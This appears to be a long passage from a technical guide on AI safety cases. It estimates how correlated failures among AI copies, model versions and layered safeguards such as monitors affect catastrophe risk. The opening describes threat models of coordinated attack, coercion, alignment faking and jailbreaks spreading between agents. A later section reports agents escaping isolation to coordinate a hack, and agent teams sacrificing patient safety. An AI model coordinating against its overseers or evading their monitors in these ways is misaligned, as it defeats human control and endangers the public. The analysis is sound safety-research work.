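*Safety Cases* describes three strategies that require many AI systems to act together. The systems could attack simultaneously, before developers have time to tighten controls. They could threaten to stop running hospitals or power grids. Or they could pool their intelligence to do something none could do alone, such as develop a biological weapon. The guide also lists reasons many systems might misbehave together. They might all be pretending to share their developers' aims while waiting for a good moment to act against them. A *jailbreak*, an input that defeats a model's safety training, might spread by instructing each system to pass it on to others. A harmful idea might spread in the same way without anyone designing it.

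A safeguard that handles single attempts well can also be overwhelmed when many arrive at once. If reviewers can investigate ten alerts a day and 200 copies of an agent make attempts within an hour, most of the actions will go ahead before anyone reviews them, unless the monitor blocks each one until someone approves it. A value of m measured on single attempts would then be far too low. Several safeguards may also fail together, since AI safety techniques can share failure modes, as *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues.

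The operator can limit simultaneous attempts by limiting how many copies have dangerous access at once. In the running example, an agent has this access for one call at a time, about twice a day, so even the all-or-nothing model would rarely have two copies able to act together. Another service could reach the same 800 opportunities by giving 200 copies access during each of four emergencies a year. N and F would be the same, but 200 copies of the all-or-nothing model could then act at once.

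Isolating the copies from one another does not rule out coordination between them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) argues that an agent with a low error rate cannot take enough bad actions to sabotage research in one working period, after which the developer resets both the agent and the data centre. The argument fails if bad actions can add up across periods. The paper acknowledges that a system might interfere with the reset, and that copies might coordinate without any contact because they run on the same underlying system and each could expect the others to choose as it does.

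Agents from OpenAI have already broken out of such isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes how they used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, over several days. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), roughly 700 supposedly isolated agents pursued goals they could not have achieved individually. Because the agents were communicating, treating them as 700 independent attempts would badly distort an estimate of a. The incident is closer to a single event when estimating how often such attacks begin.

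### Systems that may have no flaw

In the shared-flaw case, the model has a 99% chance of never making an attempt, however long it runs. Littlewood and Rushby developed this idea for simple safety software, which they call *possibly perfect*. "Perfect" software, in their sense, will never have a critical failure, however much it is used, but may have harmless defects.

The idea came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems for shutting down the reactor. The main system ran about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it had no faults, so it had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The backup was hard-wired and simple enough that an assessor could plausibly claim its design had no faults, and could attach a probability to that claim. Littlewood and Rushby interpret this probability by treating a program as a random selection from all the programs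 that might have been written for the same job. A trained model could likewise be treated as a random selection from all the models its training might have produced.

Bertolino and Strigini distinguish two extreme positions on critical software: a "statistical" one, which requires evidence from realistic testing or operation, and a "perfectionist" one, which requires convincing signs that the software has no defects. The two kinds of claim imply different risks over time. With independent attempts at 1 in 10,000, the invented service has a 55% chance of at least one attempt in ten years, and the chance keeps rising towards 100%. With the shared flaw and an unchanged model, the chance is 1.0% after one year and remains 1.0% after a century.

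A high probability that software has no catastrophic fault may not be enough to justify using it. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, imagine flight software with a 90% chance of having no such fault. That probability alone would satisfy the rule that catastrophic failures should not be expected in the lifetime of an aircraft type. But if the software, when faulty, would fail catastrophically on one flight in 100, nobody would accept the aircraft. People would also want evidence that failures would be rare even if the software did have a fault.

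Probably no language model could be possibly perfect in the full sense. Littlewood and Rushby would base that claim on the software's simplicity, a formal specification and a proof that the software meets it. Even with such evidence, they consider probabilities of imperfection between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible. No such evidence exists for a language model, and it will certainly make some mistakes because of the many rare defects that Bloomfield and Rushby describe. A narrower and more plausible claim is that a model has no lasting aim to cause harm, just as most people have no wish to burn down their workplace. The 1% in the shared-flaw case could be the probability that the model does have such an aim, but that figure would have to rest on weaker evidence than a proof.

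### How fast a clean record rules out a flaw

If a flaw causes attempts at a fraction q of opportunities, each opportunity that passes without an attempt multiplies the odds that the flaw exists by 1 − q. In the all-or-nothing model, q is 1, so one opportunity without an attempt rules the flaw out. For the shared flaw, q is 1 in 100, so the odds halve after 69 opportunities without an attempt, or about a month. After a year without an attempt, the probability of the flaw falls from 1% to about 1 in 300,000.

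Evidence about rare independent errors builds up much more slowly. Suppose the operator is unsure whether the model makes random errors at a rate of 1 in 10,000 opportunities or never makes them. A year without errors lowers the odds of the 1-in-10,000 rate by only 8%, and halving those odds takes nearly nine such years.

Some shared flaws are just as slow to rule out. Suppose a flaw causes attempts only during grid emergencies, which happen about once in ten years. A year without an emergency leaves the probability of the flaw at 1%, however many clean opportunities the year contained. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes a similar distinction in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report between *pervasive* misalignment, which appears across a wide range of inputs, and *context-dependent* misalignment, which specific inputs trigger. Anthropic's arguments against the context-dependent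 kind are weaker because it would appear more rarely. METR (2026), in a review of an earlier Anthropic report, pointed to low-severity misbehaviour that the company's alignment assessment had missed and suspected there might be more.

An assessor who assumes a drastic flaw in order to be cautious may therefore end up too optimistic. Strigini and Povyakalo work this out for software that has no fault with probability w and otherwise fails at a rate q. After n clean demands, the chance of k more is

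[w + (1 − w)(1 − q)^(n + k)] ÷ [w + (1 − w)(1 − q)^n]

The worst case is a fault with an intermediate q, because the clean record has already ruled out a fault with a very high q, and one with a very low q hardly matters. In the running example, with w at 99% and one clean year, the worst case is a fault that causes attempts at about 1 in 1,150 opportunities. The chance of an attempt in the second year is then 0.25%, nearly 800 times the chance when q is 1 in 100.

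Strigini and Povyakalo find the worst-case result useful even when w, the probability that a system is free of faults, is modest. If w is 50% for a safety system in a fleet of cars, one clean year gives at least an 80% chance of another for a fleet of the same size. If w is 90%, the chance is more than 95%. As the future period gets longer, the guaranteed chance of staying clean falls towards w, because the system may have faults too rare to have appeared so far.

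These calculations assume that attempts are independent once a is fixed. Salako and Zhao let the chance of failure depend on whether the previous run failed, and find that a system with no failures can deserve less confidence than one with a few. A plausible reason is that a long streak without failures may be the gap before a cluster, while isolated failures are evidence against clustering. They also find that if an assessor's confidence before testing is below a minimum level, a good record eventually makes the assessor less confident that the system is reliable enough.

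### New versions, tools and uses

Suppose the operator replaces the model four times a year, as in the running example, and each version has an independent 1% chance of the shared flaw and faces 200 opportunities. The chance of at least one attempt in a year rises from 1.0% to 3.4%, and the effective number of chances rises from 100 to about 350. Over ten years, the chance of at least one attempt is 29%, compared with 1.0% for a single unchanged model. The expected number of attempts is the same in both cases.

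Regulators in several industries allow a manufacturer to argue that a replacement is at least as good as the system it replaces. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, mention American rules for medical devices and French rules for railways. They then calculate how much such an argument supports. If the old system's failure probability is p, and the assessor is confident to degree c that the new one is no worse, the expected failure probability of the new system could be as high as

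1 − c(1 − p)

Suppose the operator knows that the old model's a was 1 in 10,000 and is 99% confident that the new model is no worse. The new model's average a could then be as high as about 1 in 100, which would mean eight attempts a year instead of 0.08. Even with 99.99% confidence, the average could be twice the old value. The formula is extremely cautious because it assumes that a worse model would make an attempt every time. A single trial without an attempt would rule that out.

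Littlewood and colleagues also found that an assessor who starts from the beliefs that fitted the old system will be too optimistic about the new one after clean tests, even if the new one is certainly better. Suppose the old model had a 1% chance of a flaw with q at 1 in 100, and the new model has a 1% chance of a milder flaw with q at 1 in 1,000, so it is clearly no worse. After 800 clean opportunities, the probability of the old flaw would be close to zero, but the probability of the milder one would only fall to 0.45%. The estimate of a for the new model should then be about 140 times higher than the old beliefs would suggest.

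Because developers reuse data and training methods, successive versions of a model are not entirely independent draws. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, bases its expectations about new models partly on experience with earlier ones. The August report also assumes that earlier, less capable models behave similarly because Anthropic trained them in similar ways, and argues that severe pervasive misalignment is unlikely in the new models because none appeared in the old ones. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic also doubted that such misalignment would arise without deliberate training, but became less confident of this after the Hugging Face hack. If flaws come from a shared training method, forty versions amount to far fewer than forty independent draws, but a flaw in the method could affect all of them.

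A new tool or use can also reset the count of clean opportunities, even if the model stays the same. Regulators in many industries meet claims that a system is "proven in use" (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021, *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*). Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) define perfection as never failing in a specific operating environment, so such claims depend on how closely the new use resembles the old one. Suppose the service in the running example has run for five years without an attempt, and the operator then lets the agent open and close circuit breakers directly. Its 4,000 clean opportunities are still good evidence against a flaw that would have appeared with the old tools. For a flaw that appears only when the agent can operate breakers, the count starts at zero on the day the agent gets access.

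## Measuring how far AI failures are correlated

The 1% chance of a shared flaw in the running example is invented, and an operator can't look up the true figure for a real model. But researchers can measure how often AI systems fail together on ordinary tasks. They have done this for computer programs, exam questions, forecasts and long jobs, and have mostly found far more joint failures than they would expect if the failures were independent.

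### Comparing joint failures with chance

To test for independence, researchers run several systems on the same cases and record which cases each one gets wrong. If one system fails on A of T cases and another fails on B, and their failures are independent, both should fail on about A × B ÷ T cases. A much larger overlap means the failures have something in common.

The model for such tests is a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Engineers at the time hoped to make critical software safer by having separate teams write the same program and using the majority output. If three versions each failed once in 1,000 runs, and their failures were independent, two or more would fail on the same run only about three times in a million. The Airbus A310 already used two separately written programs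 to control its flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed for too long.

Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each version first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing wouldn't remove the same faults from every version. The researchers then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the 241 output values for each input with those of a reference program.

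To work out how many joint failures to expect, they took each program's failure rate p and calculated

- P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇), the chance that no program fails on a given input
- P₁, the chance that exactly one program fails
- 1 − P₀ − P₁, the chance that two or more fail together

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If they had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of a million inputs, give or take about 11. The actual number was 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs and one from California failed on 936. If those failures were independent, the expected number of shared failures would be about 0.3, but the California program failed on all 323 inputs that the Virginia program failed on.

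About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson thought the specification was clear and attributed these mistakes to gaps in the students' understanding of mathematics. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

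Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result concerned one small program, and they thought a system with more versions might still be reliable enough. They had refuted the assumption of independence that the most optimistic calculations relied on, but had not shown that voting was useless.

### Programs written by AI agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (June 2026), with AI in place of the students. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, covering 23 models. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests and went on to the million inputs. Of those 48, 27 never failed and the worst failed 10,469 times.

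| Programs | Joint failures expected by chance | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|
| 27 by students, 1986 | about 127 | 1,255 |
| 48 by AI agents, 2026 | 115 | 429 |
| of these, 18 in Python | 24 | 419 |
| of these, 17 in Rust | 4.9 | 419 |
| of these, 13 in Pascal | 2.7 | 419 |

The agents' programs had 3.7 times as many joint failures as expected if they failed independently, compared with ten times for the students' programs. This comparison makes the agents look more independent than they were, because about three-quarters of the 115 expected joint failures involve the worst program, which failed so often that it would overlap with others by chance. Among the Rust programs, the ratio of actual to expected joint failures was 85 to 1.

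The number 419 recurs because programs in all three languages made the same geometrical mistake. They had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Of the 210 pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs, often despite differences in language or agent software.

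Ron and colleagues then simulated a majority vote for every possible group of three programs. Voting cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. That threefold reduction is useful when extra programs cost little, but if the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the average would have been about 0.3. 68% of the groups never failed, and the rest failed about 416 times on average. Voting removed the mistakes that only one program made, so the remaining failures came from the one mistake that many programs shared.

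The experiment used a single specification and produced only one program per combination. The specification has also been public for forty years, so the models may have learned from the same discussions of it.

A broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, July 2026), tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems in five languages and with three styles of prompt. Among programs that passed basic tests, a single program passed all the tests for its problem 88% of the time. A majority vote among three programs raised this to 90%, and a vote among five raised it to 91%.

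They compared each gain with the gain that independent failures would have allowed. Groups of three programs achieved 0.43 of that possible gain, and groups of five achieved 0.44. When all the programs in a group came from one model, the fractions fell to 0.27 and 0.24. Mixing prompt styles hardly helped. Groups of three achieved 0.44 of the possible gain with mixed styles and 0.41 with a shared style. Asking the same model again in different words is therefore a poor substitute for asking a different model. Adding a second model doesn't guarantee a better result either, since the best pair of models reached 97% while the best single model, GPT-OSS, reached 98% alone.

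Failures coincided more strongly on edge cases, such as the largest input that a problem allows. Excess overlap averaged 2.0 standard deviations on ordinary inputs and 3.4 on edge cases. This would be a concern for critical opportunities, which probably resemble edge cases more than routine work. However, this measure also rises with the number of tests, and each problem had about twice as many edge-case tests as ordinary ones, which may explain much of the increase.

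Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs to find out why they failed. For one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying error. They used overall quantities, such as the grid's size, to determine how values on a grid were connected, and ignored the layout. A count of joint failures can therefore miss a shared cause, because one misunderstanding can produce different failures in different programs.

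The choice of problems and models limits how far the percentages apply elsewhere. The researchers excluded problems that nearly all or hardly any programs solved, and they did not test the largest models. They argue that failures are more likely to be independent on contest problems than in real software, where specifications are vaguer and everyone can misread them.

### Agreement on wrong answers

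Comparing two systems' answers can reveal an error if the answers differ, but not if both systems give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens, using more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On another set, with more options per question, the corresponding figures were 42% and 13%.

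These chance figures assume that all the wrong options are equally tempting. Exam writers often include one that looks right, so people would also choose the same wrong answer more often than chance. But that can't easily explain why models from the same company agreed more than models from different companies. More accurate models also agreed more when wrong, even after the researchers allowed for company and size. This may be because accurate models mostly miss only the hardest questions. The answer key may also contain errors, in which case good models would agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong.

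Kim and colleagues also used one model to grade the others' answers. It overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. A monitor built on a model related to the agent could approve harmful actions for the same reason, and an operator who trusted it would then underestimate how many mistakes the agent made.

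Operators could in principle choose models that are less likely to share mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* proposes a measure that uses only the models' written output. The researchers collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared them using file compression, because two answers with similar structure take up less space when compressed together than separately. To correct for the length of each answer and the characters it contained, they repeated the comparison after shuffling the characters within each answer.

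Pairs of models that differed more on this structural measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, though the average correlation was weak, at −0.22. Differences in what the answers meant did not predict fewer shared errors once the structural measure was held fixed. Groups of five models chosen for structural diversity gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions by majority vote, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups, a small but real improvement. The researchers have not yet tested the measure on agents that use tools.

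### Correlated forecasts

Forecasts allow a finer measurement because a forecast can be slightly or badly wrong. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error on each question was the forecast probability minus the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. The correlation between errors was 0.74 to 0.82 for each pair of models. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people and concludes that the three models work almost as a single forecaster.

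Part of this correlation arises because Spiro calculates every model's error from the same outcome. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had never been in contact. The human range comes from other research, which may have used a different measure. Spiro's data show a shared bias more directly, since all three models overestimated the probability of "yes". These are older models, and newer ones may behave differently.

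*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) had ten copies of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, trade in a simulated market on which of two answers to a question was true. The correlation between any two copies' errors was 0.70. The market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy working alone, which was right 70.2% of the time.

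Begin and colleagues convert the correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent forecasters with a formula from survey sampling:

equivalent number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each forecaster's error has variance σ², the average of N independent errors has variance σ²/N. If each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance is σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. The formula gives the number of independent forecasters whose average would have the same variance. For ten copies at a correlation of 0.70, that is 10 ÷ 7.3, or about 1.4. As N grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, so a thousand copies would also be equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Consistent with this, the figure stayed between 1.41 and 1.48 in experiments with markets of 5 to 40 copies. Models from different families had a correlation of 0.40, which makes ten of them equivalent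 to about 2.2 independent forecasters.

The correlation depended partly on how developers had trained the model. Begin and colleagues compared another model, Tulu 3, before and after developers trained it on pairs of answers in which people or other models had picked the better one. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. Most of the questions concern common misconceptions, which all the models may have learned from the same texts, so the correlation may be lower on other subjects.

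### Why the 1.4 is not a number of chances

The figure of 1.4 describes how much an average improves when more forecasters contribute to it, whereas the effective number of chances concerns whether at least one attempt occurs. The two can differ widely even when the correlation is the same.

In the mixture model, the correlation between attempts at any two opportunities is the variance of a divided by ā(1 − ā), where ā is the average of a. The table compares the earlier shared-flaw case with a new invented case. Both have 800 opportunities a year, the same average a and the same correlation, about 0.01.

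| Case | Equivalent number for averaging | Effective number of chances | Chance of any attempt in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared flaw (1% chance of attempts at 1 in 100 opportunities) | about 90 | about 100 | 1.0% |
| One-in-a-million chance of an attempt at every opportunity, and otherwise independent attempts at just under 1 in 10,000 | about 90 | about 790 | 7.6% |

In the second case, almost all the correlation comes from a disaster so unlikely that it hardly affects the chance of a year without attempts. The other attempts are independent, so the service has nearly as many chances as it would with no correlation. An operator who put the measured correlation into the averaging formula would get about 90 effective chances in both cases, and in the second would understate the chance of an attempt by a factor of more than eight. The effective number of chances depends on the distribution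 of *a*, which a single correlation doesn't determine.

### Steps within one task

Failures can also be correlated within a single task. A long task gives an agent many chances to fail, and whether those chances are independent affects how quickly reliability falls as tasks get longer.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes a simple model of how an agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. It uses METR's tests of agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software, with task length measured by how long a person took. Ord found that the results fitted a constant *hazard rate*, meaning that an agent has the same chance of failing in each of those minutes, however far it has already got. Each agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task squares the agent's chance of success.

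For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time on tasks that took a person 59 minutes. A constant hazard predicts an 80% success rate at 19 minutes (METR estimated 15) and a 99% success rate only on tasks of less than a minute. Ord suggested that a long task consists of many subtasks with independent chances of failure, and that the agent fails the whole task if it fails any of them. On this account, agents are poor at recovering from mistakes.

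Ord changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a new analysis that fitted a more flexible curve to the same kind of data. The curve's parameter k is 1 if the hazard is constant and below 1 if it falls. For AI agents k was about 0.6, which means the hazard falls by about a quarter each time the length of the task doubles. For people k was about 0.37.

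A falling hazard could mean that agents become more reliable as they work on a task, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of failing in each hour on half the tasks and a 5% chance on the other half. In the first hour, 27.5% of runs fail. In the fourth hour, about 11% of the surviving runs fail because most of them are on easy tasks, even though the chance of failure on each task has not changed. Ord mentioned the possibility of such a mixture in a footnote to his first paper.

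In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that success rates for tasks of different lengths can't show whether hazards stay constant or rise as an agent works. If a curve of the type METR uses falls gradually enough, some mixture of tasks with constant hazards produces exactly the same curve, and tasks with rising hazards can produce it too.

Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data on repeated runs of the same task. In 83% of the sets of runs, the agent succeeded every time or failed every time. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. Success therefore depends a lot on the task, and rerunning an agent on a task it has failed is far from an independent chance.

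Zhao also ran four experiments with two openly available models, on an artificial task where a program could check each step. Asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which were identical in the short and long versions. Much of the effect came from the longer lists the models had to read in the long version. An operator who measures a step's error rate on short tests could therefore underestimate how often the same step fails in a long project.

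The choice of curve matters most at high reliability. Ord notes that two curves fit METR's data about equally well, but the task lengths at which they predict 99% success differ by a factor of 20. Most safeguards and agents in the running example need to succeed far more than 99% of the time, and we can't predict how they will perform at that level from data on tasks that agents often fail.

### Agents that work together

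In the studies of joint failure, the systems mostly worked separately. Agents that share a job can also change one another's behaviour, so a single agent's value of a may not apply to the team.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, each with a manager and eight programmers all running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that chose which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both goals was impossible, so the agents had to decide which one to give up.

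Teams of agents gave up more safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only about 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. Capability alone didn't determine the size of the gap, since Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models on another task.

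Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, a term from research on bystanders who don't help in an emergency because others are present. Each programmer kept to its own part of the work, so nine copies of a model did less checking than one. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, and when they noticed a danger they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent.

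Letting the agents talk in a group chat or review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system, and to make one programmer responsible for meeting them, with authority to change any file. Teams with both changes behaved about as safely as single agents.

Choosing a cheaper but less safe program is very different from attempting a catastrophe, and the researchers designed the two goals to conflict. The study still gives a reason to test agents in the arrangement they will work in. In the running example, suppose that dividing the work among a team raised the value of a from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 (another invented figure). F would rise from 0.0008 to 0.008, or one catastrophe every 125 years, even though the model, the safeguard and the number of opportunities stayed the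 same.

Agents can also influence one another even when nobody has set them up to work together. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, METR found that about 1,200 agents had been in contact and that about 700 joined in.

### From ordinary errors to harmful acts

Ordinary errors are a reasonable guide to how correlated catastrophic mistakes would be. An agent would misread a situation on a power grid for much the same reasons that agents misread a specification, such as a gap in what they have learned or an ambiguous instruction. Copies of one model would probably make the same mistake in the same situation, and models from other companies quite often would too.

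The measurements are less informative about how failures are spread over time. Most compare different systems on the same case, which helps in judging whether a monitor would catch an agent's mistake, but the effective number of chances depends on how one system behaves across 800 different cases. Two models could make all the same mistakes, and those mistakes could still be scattered unpredictably over the year.

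Correlation in deliberate harm is even harder to infer from ordinary errors, because such harm would depend more on a model's aims than on the difficulty of a case. If training gave a model a lasting aim to cause harm, every copy would have it, even if the copies' programming errors were only weakly correlated. Conversely, models from two companies might make the same geometry mistakes but have quite different aims. There seem to be no studies of harmful acts comparable to those of programs and exam answers, and such a study would need a supply of harmful acts to count.

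Staged opportunities could provide some evidence of whether failures are correlated. Suppose the operator ran two models on the same million staged opportunities, and each made attempts at 1 in 10,000 of them. If their attempts were independent, the expected number of joint attempts would be 0.01, so even one would be a strong sign of a shared cause. But if there were none, the rule of three would only limit the rate of joint attempts to 3 in a million, which is 300 times the rate under independence. Such a test can refute independence fairly easily but can hardly confirm it. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, reached the same conclusion about separately written programs, and found arguments from judgement too weak to replace the missing evidence.

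Measuring the chance of a shared flaw would take many models, because all the copies of one model count as a single draw from training. To show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of trained models have such a flaw, the operator would have to test 300 models thoroughly enough to reveal one, and find none. At four versions a year, that would take 75 years, even if successive versions were independent.

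## Calculating the joint failure of several safeguards

With one safeguard, F in the running example is eight times the target, so the operator might add another. Suppose the second safeguard also misses 1 attempt in 100 (an invented figure, like the first), and a catastrophe happens only if both miss the same attempt. Multiplying the two miss rates gives a joint PFD of 1 in 10,000. F would fall to 0.08 in 10,000 per year, about a twelfth of the target.

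The product is correct only if the second safeguard does as well on the attempts the first one missed as on attempts in general. To meet the target, the pair may miss at most 1 attempt in 800, so the second safeguard must stop at least seven in eight of the attempts that get past the first. A safeguard that stops 99% of all attempts may still fall short of this, because an attempt that gets past the first safeguard is probably harder to stop than most and may be hard for the second one too.

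### Why joint failures exceed the product

The mathematics comes from research on redundant software. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) asked how often separately written versions of a program would fail together. Like Littlewood and Rushby later, they treated each version as drawn at random from all possible programs for the job, and defined θ(x) as the proportion of those programs that fail on input x. A larger θ(x) means a more difficult input. For safeguards, x is an attempt and θ(x) is the chance that a safeguard misses it.

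For one particular attempt, assume that the two safeguards succeed or fail independently. Both then miss it with probability θ₁(x) × θ₂(x). The operator doesn't know which attempt will come next, so this has to be averaged over all attempts, weighted by how likely each one is. With E standing for the average,

P(both miss) = E[θ₁θ₂] = E[θ₁] × E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

The first term is the product of the two miss rates. The second is the covariance, which is positive if attempts that are harder than average for one safeguard to catch tend to be harder than average for the other.

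Eckhardt and Lee drew both versions from the same population of programs, so θ₁ and θ₂ are the same function and the covariance is the variance of θ. A variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, two versions fail together more often on average than the product of their failure rates, even if the teams that wrote them had no contact with each other.

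They illustrate this with a pair of coins. In one set of conditions each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and in another 60% of the time. If both sets are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails in 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 26% of cases, instead of the 25% expected if the coins were independent.

The gap between the joint failure rate calculated by assuming independence and the actual rate is much larger when failures are rare and concentrated. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example in which every program handles the same 99% of demands correctly, and the remaining 1% vary in difficulty. A single program fails on 0.58% of demands. If two programs failed independently, they would both fail on 0.0034% of demands, but in the example they both fail on 0.37%, about 110 times as often.

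The same can happen in the running example. Suppose that 1% of attempts are hard, and each safeguard misses half of those and about 0.5% of the rest. Each still misses about 1 in 100 overall. But about 1 attempt in 400 gets past both, which is 25 times the product of their miss rates and makes F twice the target. The second safeguard misses about 25% of the attempts that get past the first, because half of those attempts are hard.

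Eckhardt and Lee mostly studied majority votes among several programs. They had no data on how difficulty varies, so they chose a distribution that seemed reasonable to them, in which a single program fails about twice in 10,000 runs. Under that distribution, a vote among five programs reduced failures about a hundredfold. If the programs had failed independently, the reduction would have been more than 100,000-fold. Getting below one failure in a billion took 17 programs, compared with five under independence.

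Adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong on any input where more than half of the possible programs fail. An operator who has AI reviewers vote on proposed actions runs the same risk with the harmful attempts that are hardest to detect. If any single reviewer can block an action, extra reviewers can't make a miss more likely, though they will block more harmless actions.

These results are averages over all the pairs or groups that people might have built. Two programs whose faults lie in different places may never fail together. Littlewood and colleagues report that in Knight and Leveson's data, groups of three student programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, yet some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs. An operator therefore has to study the particular pair of safeguards in use.

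### Safeguards that work in different ways

Eckhardt and Lee's model describes teams that work separately but are free to choose their own methods. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended it to teams that must use different methods. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* calls this *forced diversity*. Each method has its own function θ, so the covariance is no longer a variance and can be negative. Two programs can then fail together less often than if they failed independently.

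Suppose that each safeguard in the running example still misses half of a hard 1% of attempts and 0.5% of the rest, but no attempt is hard for both. With no change in either safeguard's overall miss rate, the pair now misses about 1 attempt in 13,000, which is better than the 1 in 10,000 it would miss if their failures were independent.

Valve testing is a simple example of how two safeguards can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. In a booklet of worked exercises on safety systems, Rausand and Lundteigen (2017) consider two shutdown valves that operators test every six months. A valve is most likely to have a hidden fault just before its test, so the time since the last test corresponds to difficulty. The table leaves out failures from common causes.

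| Test schedule | Probability that both valves are faulty |
|---|---|
| Product of the two average PFDs | 2.1 in 100,000 |
| Both valves tested on the same day | 2.8 in 100,000 |
| Tests three months apart | 1.8 in 100,000 |

An operator who checks whether two AI monitors are still running could get the same kind of benefit by staggering the checks, but only against outages.

To protect against misjudgements, the operator needs safeguards that are unlikely to misjudge the same attempts. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that fixed rules and formal proofs don't share the blind spots of a language model. But their coverage is limited, because a rule that forbids one command doesn't prevent a harmful use of another. Two monitors from different companies provide less diversity, since their developers probably trained them on much of the same public text. Reid, O'Callaghan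 and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, use the term "monoculture collapse" for the joint failure of agents built on similar models.

### The beta-factor model

Engineers seldom know how θ varies, so for hardware they usually replace the covariance with a single number. The *beta-factor model* assumes that a share β of each component's failures come from causes that disable all the components at once, and that the rest are independent. For two safeguards that each miss a fraction m of attempts,

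P(both miss) = ((1 − β)m)² + βm

If m is 1 in 100 and β is 10%, the independent part is 0.009² = 0.000081 and the common part is 0.001. The total is about 1.08 in 1,000, and nearly all of it comes from the common part.

| β | Attempts that both miss | Share of the first safeguard's misses that the second also misses | F, per 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.10 in 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 |
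| 5% | 0.59 in 1,000 | 6% | 0.47 |
| 10% | 1.08 in 1,000 | 11% | 0.86 |
| 20% | 2.06 in 1,000 | 21% | 1.65 |
| 100% | 10 in 1,000 | 100% | 8.0 |

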